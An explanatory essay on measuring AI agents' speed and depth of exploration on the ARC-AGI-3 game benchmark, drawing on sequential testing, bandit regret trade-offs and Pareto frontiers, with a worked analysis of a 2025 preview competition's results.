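# Speed and depth of exploration in the evaluation of AI agents: Pareto frontiers and the limits of a single score

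## Interactive tasks and the ways of counting an agent's work

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by repeatedly taking an action, receiving the result, and using it to choose the next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. In an unfamiliar task, an agent can use its actions to learn how the task works or to try to finish it. How to divide effort between the two is an old problem in statistics and decision theory. It is also a practical problem for people who build benchmarks, because they usually want a single score, and an agent that learned a great deal slowly can get the same score as one that finished quickly but knew little about the task.

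The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game or a web browser. An observation is what the environment sends back, and an action is one input to the environment. Many game-like tasks are divided into levels, which the agent must finish in order. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first observation until the agent wins, stops or uses up its budget. The harness is the software between the model and the environment that passes observations to the model, stores the model's notes and gives it tools.

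An agent's score reflects both the model and the harness it runs in. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations, the model solved all six levels.

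Many older tests have no environment in this sense. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two well-known reasoning tests from 2019 and 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured input and output grids and must produce the output for a new input. Every solver sees the same examples and has all the evidence from the start, and the evaluator only has to check the answer.

In an interactive task, the evidence an agent sees depends on what it does. An agent that never clicks on the blue square never learns what the square is for, however well it reasons. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation's report introducing the successor to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, puts exploration first among the four abilities the benchmark targets. The others are modeling the environment, working out a goal, and planning.

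ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) divides a player's actions into exploration, which is for learning the rules or the goal, and execution, which is for carrying out a plan. For example, suppose six unlabelled switches control a cart on a floor of squares. Four of them move the cart one square, each in a different direction, and two do nothing. The cart has to reach a square five to the right and two up. Someone who knows the switches needs seven presses. A careful newcomer first presses every switch once, which takes six actions and leaves the cart where it began because the four moves cancel out. The newcomer then makes the seven presses, for a total of thirteen actions, six of exploration and seven of execution.

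A hastier newcomer happens to press "right" first and keeps pressing until the cart is in the correct column, which takes five presses. The next switch is "left", which takes one press to try and another to undo. The third is "up", and two presses of it complete the task. This player used nine actions, four fewer than the careful one, but still doesn't know what half the panel does.

ARC Prize writes that every player must explore before executing a strategy. This is roughly true, but the hasty player's first press both revealed what a switch does and moved the cart closer to the mark. Although the total number of actions is easy to count, dividing it into exploration and execution is often a matter of judgement.

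Real agents show the same two phases. StochasticGoose, which won a small competition on preview games in 2025, used a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. In one game, it made nearly 350 clicks without result before it found what was clickable and began to exploit it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more recent agent that explores in a much more orderly way. It tests its guesses about a game with short batches of actions, then writes the confirmed rules and the ruled-out hypotheses into files it can consult later.

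### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the main example in what follows. It is a set of 135 small video games without instructions. At each turn, the agent receives one picture, or a short sequence of pictures if something moves, and sends one action. Each picture is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nothing changes while the agent thinks, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage within the game.

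The player has up to five keys, an undo key, and a click on a single cell. Each game uses only some of these controls, and the interface lists which ones. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the interface shows that clicking is possible but not which of the 4,096 cells respond, so the player has to find out. The player can also reset, which restarts the current level and is the only move left after a loss. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a study of coding agents on these games, notes that a reset counts as an action like any other.

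The standard prompt includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for replying, but doesn't explain what counts as winning. In one of the preview games, the player steers an object around a map and has to transform a symbol until it matches another. In a second game, the player shifts volume between objects until they reach given heights. The designers ruled out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that a player has to rely on elementary notions of objects, space, simple physics and other creatures' intentions.

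Each game is designed to have at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far, so a rule discovered early can be useful several levels later. The 25 public games have six to ten levels each, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 in total.

Those 25 games are open to anyone. The Foundation withholds two further sets of 55 games each. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, whose providers necessarily see the games pass through their servers, and reserves the fully private set for its yearly competition. Outside researchers have to work with the public games, so much of the published evidence on exploration comes from these 25.

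Sources disagree on whether the public games are easier or harder than the hidden ones. The Foundation's report calls the public games materially easier and warns against reading anything into scores on them. ARC Prize's later testing policy states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that ARC Prize expects higher scores on those. A public score is therefore a poor guide to a semi-private score, which could be higher or lower.

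### Human players

A count of actions means little without a baseline, and ARC-AGI-3 uses a human one. The Foundation invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they solved. Participants received no instructions for the games. Staff prompted them to finish a game after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30.

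Only first attempts counted, because persistent players in the preview had practised a game until they reached the smallest possible number of actions. By then they had nothing left to explore, so their runs measured only execution. Players could restart the current level, but they could not return to a finished level or play the same game twice.

About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation admitted it only if at least two of them independently completed every level. According to the report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, most of which never entered the benchmark. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

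The Foundation sums this up by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that every game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person solves all of them, or even most. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the plays and full solutions for every public game. All ten players of one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 plays, or about 42%, ended in a full solution.

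Even this figure probably understates what people could do if they had to. Unsuccessful attempts had a median length of 5.9 minutes, far below the 20-minute mark, and a stuck player could earn the same $5 on the next game. The Foundation discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through games with hardly any effort, but for everyone else it was still sensible to give up early.

The Foundation uses these plays to set a human baseline for each level. It ranks the first-time players who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle count, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of players is even. The baseline excludes people who got stuck, so on a hard level an agent has to match the typical successful player, who may be much better than the typical player. The benchmark's score, RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency), compares the agent's actions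 with this baseline level by level and combines the result with how far the agent got.

In March 2026, every frontier model the Foundation tested scored below 1% on the semi-private games. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* list OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

### What "fast" and "deep" can mean

An evaluator could count things other than actions. The Foundation's report names data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, and describes combining them all into the number of actions as an "opinionated" decision. Its main argument for counting actions is that they allow a direct comparison between people and machines. The count also exposes brute force, since an agent that tries everything takes many actions.

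Money is a poor common unit for comparing human and agent work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that a human attempt at a game costs about $12.78 based on the participants' fee, but less than a tenth of a cent based on the electricity a brain would use. Neither figure is wrong, yet they differ by a factor of about 19,000.

Counting actions leaves out reasoning, tool calls and calculations that never reach the environment. An agent may write a program that simulates ten thousand moves and pick the best sequence, but only the moves it submits count. Such an agent is fast by the official count, even though it may take a lot of time or money to run.

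The same run can look quite different depending on the measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run on the public games in which an agent completed 143 of the 183 levels in 8.2 hours. On the completed levels, the median ratio of its actions to the human baseline was 0.77, or about a quarter fewer actions than the human. Its mean score was 59.4%. The ratio excludes the 40 levels the agent never solved, because they have no action count to compare, so the ratio alone would make the agent look better than people.

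More thinking can lower the total cost. When the Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with its plainer harness, the whole set cost $26,098 at the setting with the most thinking and $49,791 at the setting with none.

"Deep" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to how much an agent knows about the rules, how many levels it has reached, or how long it reasons before it acts. An agent can easily be deep in one of these senses and not in the others. A player who presses keys at random wins the first level of one public game about once in 355 tries, and so reaches level two with no knowledge of the rules. The careful newcomer at the switch panel knew every switch after six presses but had not yet moved the cart one square nearer to its mark. A language model can also produce pages of reasoning about a game from a single picture, in which case the length of the reasoning is a poor measure of what the model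 has found out.

From here on, each of these quantities keeps a name of its own.

| Quantity | Everyday word | Name from here on |
|---|---|---|
| How few actions an agent needs to solve a task | fast | speed |
| Hours, tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) or dollars | fast, cheap | time, tokens or cost, always named as such |
| How much an agent learns about the environment's rules | deep | depth of exploration |
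| How many levels or goals an agent completes | deep, far | progress |
| How much computation a model spends on thinking | deep | reasoning effort |

Users often choose an agent's reasoning effort from a list of named levels. For GPT-6 Astra, the levels are "none", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max". Evaluators can read speed, progress and reasoning effort from a log or a settings file, but not depth of exploration, because a log records what an agent did without showing what it learned.

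## When exploring first saves actions and when it costs them

At the switch panel, the careful player used four extra actions by exploring first, largely because mistakes there are easy to undo. A wrong press uses one action, plus at most one more to undo it, so knowing the switches in advance saves little. In an environment where mistakes were harder to undo, exploring first could easily have saved actions overall.

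A small puzzle shows when exploring first saves actions. Suppose that one of eight equally likely rules governs a level. The agent can run a probe, which takes two actions and rules out half of the remaining rules. It can also stop probing at any point and guess one of the rules that are left. If the guess is right, the agent finishes the level in six more actions. If it is wrong, the agent wastes w actions before it learns the right rule, and then needs the same six.

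After d probes, the bet is right with probability 2ᵈ/8. The average total is therefore

2d + 6 + w(1 − 2ᵈ/8)

where 2d is the cost of exploration, 6 the cost of execution, and the last term the penalty for a wrong bet multiplied by its probability.

| Probes before the bet | Chance that the bet is right | Average actions if w = 4 | Average actions if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 9.5 | 14.75 |
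| 1 | 1/4 | 11 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

The agent should bet at once if a mistake wastes four actions, but if a mistake wastes ten, it should probe until only one rule is left, which saves 2.75 actions on average compared with betting at once. The two policies take the same number of actions on average when a mistake wastes w = 48/7 actions, or about 6.9.

Speed and depth of exploration conflict only below that value. Above it, the agent that learns the rule before committing also finishes in fewer actions. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) analyses a two-rule environment above that value, where one action reveals the rule, a wrong commitment adds many actions, and more exploring always reduces the total number of actions.

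The best amount of exploring thus depends on both the environment and what the agent already knows. An agent that always makes three probes plays perfectly in one game and wastes actions in another. It can't just look up w, because it usually doesn't yet know how many actions a mistake wastes. If experience with similar games lets the agent give one of the eight rules a probability of 90%, betting at once takes only seven actions on average, even when w = 10.

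In the table, with w = 10, one or two probes are worse than none. Each probe removes one bit of uncertainty, but the first raises the chance of a correct bet by 1/8, the second by 1/4 and the third by 1/2. Stopping after one or two probes is never the best policy in this puzzle, whatever the value of w. Someone who tried a little exploration and saw the action count go up would be wrong to conclude that exploring doesn't save actions.

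This pattern depends on what the agent learns from a wrong bet. In the puzzle so far, a wrong bet uses up w actions but then reveals the true rule. Suppose instead that it rules out only the rule the agent bet on, and that the agent keeps betting until it is right. With w = 4, betting at once now takes 20 actions on average instead of 9.5, because the agent makes an average of 3.5 wrong bets. The best number of probes also rises gradually with w: none if w is below 1, one if it is between 1 and 2, two if it is between 2 and 4, and three above that. Moderate exploration therefore makes sense in this version but not in the original, even though the rules, probes and execution are the same.

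### Testing a coin

Every probe in the puzzle gives a definite answer, but more often a test only makes one explanation more likely than another, so the agent has to decide how much evidence is enough. Mathematicians know the exact best trade-off for the simplest problem of this type.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and a tester tosses it to find out which. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results so far if the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, divided by their probability if it is 0.4. The ratio starts at 1. Each head multiplies it by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5, so it depends only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. After seven heads and three tails, the difference is four and the ratio is 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1 in favour of 0.6.

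The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, turns this ratio into a stopping rule. The tester chooses an upper and a lower limit in advance and updates the ratio after every toss. The tester stops and decides for 0.6 if the ratio reaches the upper limit, or for 0.4 if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise tosses again. The limits determine the error rates. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the upper limit is about 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the lower is about 1/19.

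Wald also approximated the average number of tosses. On average, each toss moves the logarithm of the ratio towards the correct limit by 0.2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.081. For an error rate α in both directions, the test therefore takes about (1 − 2α) × ln((1 − α)/α) / 0.081 tosses. The last column of the table shows roughly how many tosses a tester needs when they fix the number beforehand and go with the majority.

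| Chance of error | Average tosses, sequential test | Tosses, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | about 40 |
| 5% | 33 | about 65 |
| 1% | 56 | about 130 |

The saving comes from runs in which one side quickly takes a clear lead, so the tester can stop early. The saving is 50% or more in many cases, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. Wald's figures are slightly optimistic for a real coin because they assume that the ratio is exactly at the limit when the test stops, whereas leads come in whole numbers. A tester who wants at most 5% error has to wait for a lead of eight, which takes 37 tosses on average and gives an error of 3.8%.

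Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error probabilities no larger than those of the sequential test needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The sequential tests therefore form a Pareto frontier between the average number of tosses and the chance of error. Any test that beats one of them on one measure does worse on the other.

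Along this frontier, reducing the error from 10% to 5% takes 11 more tosses, and reducing it from 5% to 1% takes another 23. After that, each tenfold reduction takes a little under 30 more.

Where on the frontier the tester should stop depends on how bad a mistake is, as in the puzzle, and the theorem doesn't determine that. If a wrong decision is as bad as having to make 100 tosses, the tester should stop at a lead of four, which takes about 13 tosses on average and gives the wrong answer one time in six. If it is as bad as 1,000 tosses, the best lead is ten or eleven, which takes about 50 tosses. Both testers are on the frontier, so tossing less doesn't make one a better statistician than the other.

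The guarantee also holds only for the two possibilities the tester had in mind. Suppose the tester waits for a lead of twenty, which takes about 100 tosses if the coin is one of the two expected types. If the coin is fair, neither side builds a lead except by chance, and the test takes 400 tosses on average. A test with a fixed number of tosses and the same accuracy on the two expected coins would need fewer than 300. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes this weakness for values between the two hypotheses, and it matters a lot for agents, because the true explanation is often not among those they are considering.

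### Bandit problems

Every toss uses the same amount of the tester's resources. In other problems, the tests themselves differ in value. For example, a doctor who tries out a treatment on a patient is also treating that patient. Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player chooses among several arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. In each round, the player pulls one arm and sees its reward.

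Regret measures how much worse the player does than someone who knew the best arm from the start. Cumulative regret is the total shortfall over all pulls. Simple regret is the gap between the best arm's average payout and that of the arm the player recommends at the end. Suppose three arms pay out one coin with probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. A player who pulls each arm ten times and then recommends the second has a cumulative regret of 10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 and a simple regret of 0.1.

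Whether cumulative or simple regret matters more depends on the application. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast trials of a treatment for a severe disease with tests of a cosmetic cream. In the disease trials, every patient who receives the wrong treatment is a serious loss, so cumulative regret is the right measure. The cream's maker can test several formulas before selling any, and cares only about the quality of the final product. In terms of the games, low cumulative regret is loosely similar to speed, and low simple regret to depth of exploration, although simple regret covers only knowledge of which arm is best.

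One might hope that a good player would do well on both, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that this isn't possible in the long run. Suppose that a strategy guarantees a cumulative regret after n rounds of at most a constant times some function ε(n), for every set of arms that pay either 0 or 1. Then take any three or more such arms whose probabilities of paying are all different and all below 1. For at least one way of ordering these arms, the expected simple regret is at least

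(Δ/2) × e^(−D·ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger this lower bound. The condition about ordering is there because a player who always pulls the first arm would have no regret at all if that arm happened to be the best.

A run of bad luck can make the best arm look bad. An arm that gives a reward with probability 0.6 will give none in five pulls about 1% of the time, and none in twenty pulls about once in a hundred million times. More pulls would correct the mistake, but a player who wants low cumulative regret must limit pulls of an arm that looks worthless.

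With the best strategies for cumulative regret, that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds n, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the number of times they pull a bad arm. Because they pull bad arms so rarely, their simple regret shrinks at best like a power of n. Pulling all the arms equally often leads to very high cumulative regret, but its simple regret shrinks exponentially with n. A later survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), concludes that the two goals call for different algorithms.

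This conclusion depends on the number of rounds. Bubeck and colleagues compared equal sampling with UCB (upper confidence bound), a well-known strategy for keeping cumulative regret low. UCB always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the arm's average so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player pulls that arm more often. Equal sampling leads to better recommendations when the number of rounds is large. When the number is moderate, and especially when there are many arms, UCB leads to better recommendations because it quickly stops wasting pulls on poor arms.

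They found that little can be said in general about small numbers of rounds, and they advise applying their lower bound only to the long run. In their simulations, the advantage of equal sampling never became visible, because by the time it would appear, the simple regret is usually too small for a computer to represent. So over a limited number of rounds, a player who tries to maximize earnings may also learn well which option is best.

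Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, put numbers on the trade-off for a fixed number of pulls. Their example is a company that can run 1,000 tests on ten candidate vaccines. It wants to find the best one while exposing as few participants as possible to the others. Instead of simple regret, they use the probability of recommending the wrong arm. They assume that there is a single best arm, that every other arm is worse by at least Δ, and that rewards lie within a range of width R. If a strategy for L arms keeps the probability of failure at or below e^(−φ)/4 on all problems of this kind, its cumulative regret in the worst case is at least

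φ(L − 1)R / (8Δ).

For ten arms, rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure implies a worst-case regret of at least 18, equivalent to 180 pulls of an arm 0.1 worse than the best. The minimum is 36 for a 1% chance and 62 for 0.1%. This bound rises linearly as the logarithm of the chance of failure falls, as the number of coin tosses did. Halving the gap also doubles the bound, because telling similar arms apart takes many more pulls.

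Zhong and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this bound, a variant of UCB with one adjustable parameter, γ. A smaller γ gives rarely pulled arms a larger bonus, so the player explores more, recommends the wrong arm less often and accumulates more regret. In some regimes, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic terms, and the match is closest when all the inferior arms are equally bad. Their example of such a regime has 256 arms and at least a million pulls, where the best arm gives a reward half the time and the others 45% of the time.

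*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) examines whether exploration should come first at all. It considers two arms with normally distributed rewards whose averages differ by a known gap Δ, over a long horizon of T rounds. The best achievable regret is about 4(ln T)/Δ if the player explores for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to one arm. It falls to about (ln T)/Δ if the player uses Wald's sequential test to decide when to stop exploring, and to half of that if the player never commits and keeps mixing exploration with exploitation.

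Committing and mixing still differ by a factor of two when the gap is unknown. A player who commits can no longer react if the chosen arm starts to do worse than expected. An agent in a game can also mix exploration with execution, for instance by checking during execution whether each move has the effect it predicted, and returning to exploration when one doesn't.

### What does not carry over to games

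Bandit theory supports the general idea that learning requires giving something up and that the right amount of exploration depends on the stakes. However, its formulas don't apply directly to a game with hidden rules.

The coin tester knows the coin is one of two types, and the bandit player knows the best arm is one of ten. An agent new to an ARC-AGI-3 game has no such list of possibilities, so it has to invent candidate rules. If the true rule isn't among them, careful testing can leave the agent confident in the best of several wrong explanations, and more probes don't fix this. A probe is sometimes most useful when it produces a result that doesn't fit any of the candidates.

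Another difference is that an action in a game changes the situation the agent faces next, while a pull leaves the slot machines unchanged. A key that moves an object in an open space may do nothing next to a wall, so the agent can't treat each key as an arm with one fixed value. To test an idea, it may first need ten actions to reach the right place. But games have much less noise. ARC Prize checks its games by replaying recorded playthroughs, which must play out the same way each time, so an agent rarely needs to repeat a test in the same situation. The difficulty is working out how far a single result generalises.

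An agent also can't take back some moves. A bandit player who pulls a bad arm loses a little reward and can pull a better one in the next round. In a game, however, an exploratory move may lose the level or push an object into a corner where it gets stuck. Some games offer an undo key, but undoing uses an action too, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* notes that a reset never returns the agent to a completed level. An agent on level three can therefore recheck something from level two only within level three.

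To add this risk to the eight-rule puzzle, suppose that w = 10, each probe has a one in ten chance of ruining the level, and the agent needs ten actions to get back to where it was. The agent still learns from the failed probe. The risk adds three actions on average to the three probes, so full probing takes 15 actions, slightly more than the 14.75 for betting at once. A fairly small risk is therefore enough to make betting at once the better choice. If the loss were permanent, no number of saved actions could make up for it, and the agent would have to choose its probes by how safe they are as well as by how much they reveal.

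The sharpest bandit results hold over very long horizons, but game levels are short. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a game whose first level takes fewer than five actions and whose sixth takes about 50. Results that hold as the number of rounds grows without limit are weak evidence about how a strategy performs over 50 actions. The ranking of two strategies can reverse between moderate and long horizons, as the comparison between UCB and equal sampling shows.

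### Knowledge that is useful in later levels

In ARC-AGI-3, knowing a rule usually remains useful after the level ends, because later levels reuse what earlier ones introduced. So far, we have counted only the rule's value within a single level.

In the original puzzle with w = 4, betting at once takes 9.5 actions and full probing takes 12. If a second level follows the same rule and also takes six actions to execute, an agent that probed on the first level needs 18 actions for both. An agent that bets and carries over what it learned from the outcome needs only 15.5. But an agent that gets through each level by trial and error and remembers nothing useful needs 19. For such an agent, the break-even value of w drops from 6.9 on one level to about 1.1 over six, so exploring first saves actions even when mistakes waste few of them.

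Whether early exploration helps on later levels therefore depends on what the agent would otherwise have learned while playing. The hasty player at the switch panel is an intermediate case, having identified three switches and left three unknown, one of which moves the cart down. If the next level requires moving down, the player will press one useless switch on average before finding the right one. Even with that extra press, the hasty player remains ahead over the two levels. If a wrong press on the second level were fatal, the six careful presses on the first would be well worth making.

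In medical and commercial experiments, similarly, an experimenter tests treatments on some people and then gives everyone else the one that looks best. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, worked out the Pareto frontier between the length of such an experiment and the total regret across the population. An experimenter can always keep both length and regret within twice their minimum values. Minimizing regret, however, makes the experiment longer than the shortest possible one by a factor with no upper limit.

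In Qin and Russo's model, testing is worthwhile because many people are still to be treated, and they all benefit from what the experimenter has learned. Qin and Russo warn that their results don't apply when the population is small or experiments are expensive. It can then be better to settle quickly for a treatment that may not be the best. Their simulation uses a population of 100 million, while a player who has finished the first level of a six-level game has only five levels left. The parallel therefore supports the argument that exploring early helps later, but it doesn't show how much.

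The way ARC-AGI-3 counts actions also favors exploring early. Each level has its own score, and later levels carry more weight, so the sixth counts six times as much as the first. Extra actions on the first level lower only that level's score, which matters least. Because the first level is a tutorial, it should also be an easy place to try things out, although it can't teach everything that comes later. As the game goes on, fewer levels remain in which new knowledge could be useful, and each wasted action tends to fall on a level that counts for more.

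## How a Pareto frontier is drawn and read

How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake is and how many levels remain, so two evaluators can reasonably prefer different agents based on the same results. But if one agent finished more levels than another in fewer actions, no evaluator who cares only about levels and actions has a reason to choose the second. A Pareto frontier, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of agents left after removing every agent that loses such a comparison.

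To state this exactly, let L be the number of levels an agent completes and A the number of actions it uses. Agent j dominates agent i if

Lⱼ ≥ Lᵢ and Aⱼ ≤ Aᵢ,

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent in the comparison dominates. With more than two measures, the rule is the same: the dominating agent must be at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

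Two agents with different results are incomparable if neither dominates the other. For example, an agent that completes 13 levels in 100,000 actions is incomparable with one that completes 11 levels in 40,000 actions. Dominance therefore gives only a partial ranking, and any complete ranking also requires a judgement about how many actions a level is worth.

### The preview competition of 2025

In August 2025, ARC Prize published the results of a 30-day competition on early ARC-AGI-3 games. It received twelve entries, tested eight on three hidden games and listed seven. The figures are out of date, since the best models have gone from below 1% to 100% on the finished benchmark, but the list is short enough to work through by hand.

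| Agent | Actions | Levels | Score | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Engine | 79 | 1 | 3.70% | nobody |
| Play Zero | 7,226 | 5 | 4.37% | nobody |
| Fluxonian | 11,890 | 5 | 8.04% | Play Zero |
| GuidedRandomAgent | 39,881 | 11 | 2.24% | nobody |
| Blind Squirrel | 109,108 | 13 | 6.71% | nobody |
| StochasticGoose | 255,964 | 18 | 12.58% | nobody |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | 278,158 | 12 | 3.64% | Blind Squirrel, StochasticGoose |

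The four agents that completed the most levels all used refined forms of random search. Blind Squirrel, for example, kept a map of the screens it had seen and stopped trying actions that changed nothing or led back to earlier screens. The three agents that completed fewer levels used language models. One of these, Fluxonian, had its model write short programs to play the games.

With two measures, there is a quick way to find the frontier. Sort the agents by number of actions, fewest first, and if two agents used the same number, put the one with more levels first. Then go down the list, keeping track of the highest number of levels so far. Keep an agent if it beats that number and discard it otherwise. This works because everyone further down the list used at least as many actions, so a later agent can earn its place only by completing more levels. (If two agents have identical results on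 both measures, neither dominates the other, so they stay or go together.)

Tomas Engine comes first in the table and sets the record at one level. Play Zero raises it to five. Fluxonian only matches that, so it drops out. GuidedRandomAgent, Blind Squirrel and StochasticGoose raise the record to 11, 13 and 18. Explore It Till You Solve It completes 12 levels but also drops out, because it comes after an agent that completed more. This leaves five agents on the frontier.

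For seven agents, checking all 21 pairs would be as easy as sorting, but for longer lists sorting is much faster. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) compares up to 1,681 ways of assigning language models to the roles in a workflow. Checking every pair would take about 1.4 million comparisons, but sorting takes fewer than 20,000. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) describes related methods for three or more measures, which also begin by sorting.

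On a chart with actions on the horizontal axis and levels on the vertical, the frontier is a staircase that rises to the right. Its height at 100,000 actions is 11 because GuidedRandomAgent completed 11 levels, the most of any listed agent that used 100,000 actions or fewer. Many published charts instead join the points with sloping lines, which suggests that results between the points are achievable. That depends on whether a user can mix agents.

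Fluxonian is removed from the frontier because of Play Zero, although both completed the same number of levels. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) plot the accuracy of coding agents against their cost and keep an agent on the frontier unless another is significantly better on both measures. Under that rule alone, Fluxonian would stay on the frontier.

A place on the frontier can also mean very little. Tomas Engine crashed often, according to ARC Prize. It stopped after 79 actions and is undominated mainly because no other agent stopped that early. An agent that took no actions and completed no levels would also be undominated.

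### Why the scores tell a different story

The last two columns of the table don't match well. Fluxonian has the second-highest score even though it is dominated, while GuidedRandomAgent is undominated and has the lowest. Explore It Till You Solve It completed twelve levels but scored slightly less than Tomas Engine, which completed one.

This is possible because the total includes every action, while the score is calculated level by level. For the preview score, a forerunner of RHAE, ARC Prize compared an agent's actions on each completed level with the human baseline, scored each game and averaged the game scores. Actions on an unfinished level increase the agent's total but don't affect its score, because such a level counts as zero.

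Suppose a game has two levels and people need ten actions for each. One agent finishes the first level in ten actions, then uses 5,000 on the second without finishing it. Another finishes both levels in 200 actions each. The second agent dominates the first because it finishes two levels instead of one and uses 400 actions instead of 5,010. But if each level's score is the human action count divided by the agent's, the first agent averages 50% and the second 5%.

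Tomas Engine's score fits this account. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) reports that each preview game had between eight and ten levels. If all levels counted equally, an agent that matched the human baseline on one level of a nine-level game and completed nothing else in the three games would score 1/27, or 3.70%, which is exactly Tomas Engine's score. On the same assumptions, the twelve levels that Explore It Till You Solve It completed were together worth slightly less than one level played at the human baseline.

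Rudakov and colleagues, who built that agent, trace many of its actions to a bug. The agent kept a graph of the screens it had seen and always headed for the nearest action it hadn't tried. Because of the bug, it did not mark an action as tried if the action reset the level, so it could choose the same action again and again. The organisers stopped each run after eight hours at ten actions per second, or 288,000 actions for the three games together, and the agent used 97% of them. Its total therefore reflects the bug and the cut-off more than the number of actions it needed for the levels it solved.

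*ARC-AGI-3* gives another reason for scoring level by level. Late levels can take many times as many actions as the first. If the evaluator looked only at the total, even a 10% loss of efficiency on a late level would hide almost anything the agent did on the first.

Total actions are therefore a poor measure of speed, which is the number of actions an agent needs for the tasks it solves. The table also has no measure of depth of exploration, so it can't show a speed–depth frontier. It shows a frontier between progress and total actions, and other measures give different frontiers. If score replaces levels as the measure of progress, GuidedRandomAgent and Blind Squirrel leave the frontier and Fluxonian joins it. If the frontier uses levels and score but not actions, StochasticGoose is the only agent on it because it dominates all the others.

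### Weighted sums and the convex hull

The simplest way to turn a frontier into a ranking is to put a price on one measure in terms of the other. If a level is worth v actions, an agent's value is

v × L − A.

This is a weighted sum. Anyone who picks the agent with the highest sum, using a positive v, will pick one on the frontier, because an agent that dominates another always has a higher sum. Which frontier agent they pick depends on v.

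| Worth of one level, in actions | Agent with the highest value |
|---|---|
| below about 1,790 | Tomas Engine |
| about 1,790 to 5,440 | Play Zero |
| about 5,440 to 30,870 | GuidedRandomAgent |
| above about 30,870 | StochasticGoose |

Blind Squirrel never has the highest value, even though no agent dominates it. It completed two more levels than GuidedRandomAgent but used 69,227 more actions, so it has the higher value only if a level is worth more than about 34,600 actions. StochasticGoose completed five more levels than Blind Squirrel and used 146,856 more actions, so it has the higher value if a level is worth more than about 29,400 actions. However many actions a level is worth, at least one of these two agents beats Blind Squirrel.

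A string stretched tightly over the chart's points from Tomas Engine to StochasticGoose would touch Play Zero and GuidedRandomAgent and pass above Blind Squirrel. It would trace the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The frontier members on this edge, called supported, are the ones that some weighted sum selects. Unsupported members such as Blind Squirrel lie in a dent. Emmerich and Deutz call weighted sums proper, since they give only undominated results, but not exhaustive, since they can't reach all of them.

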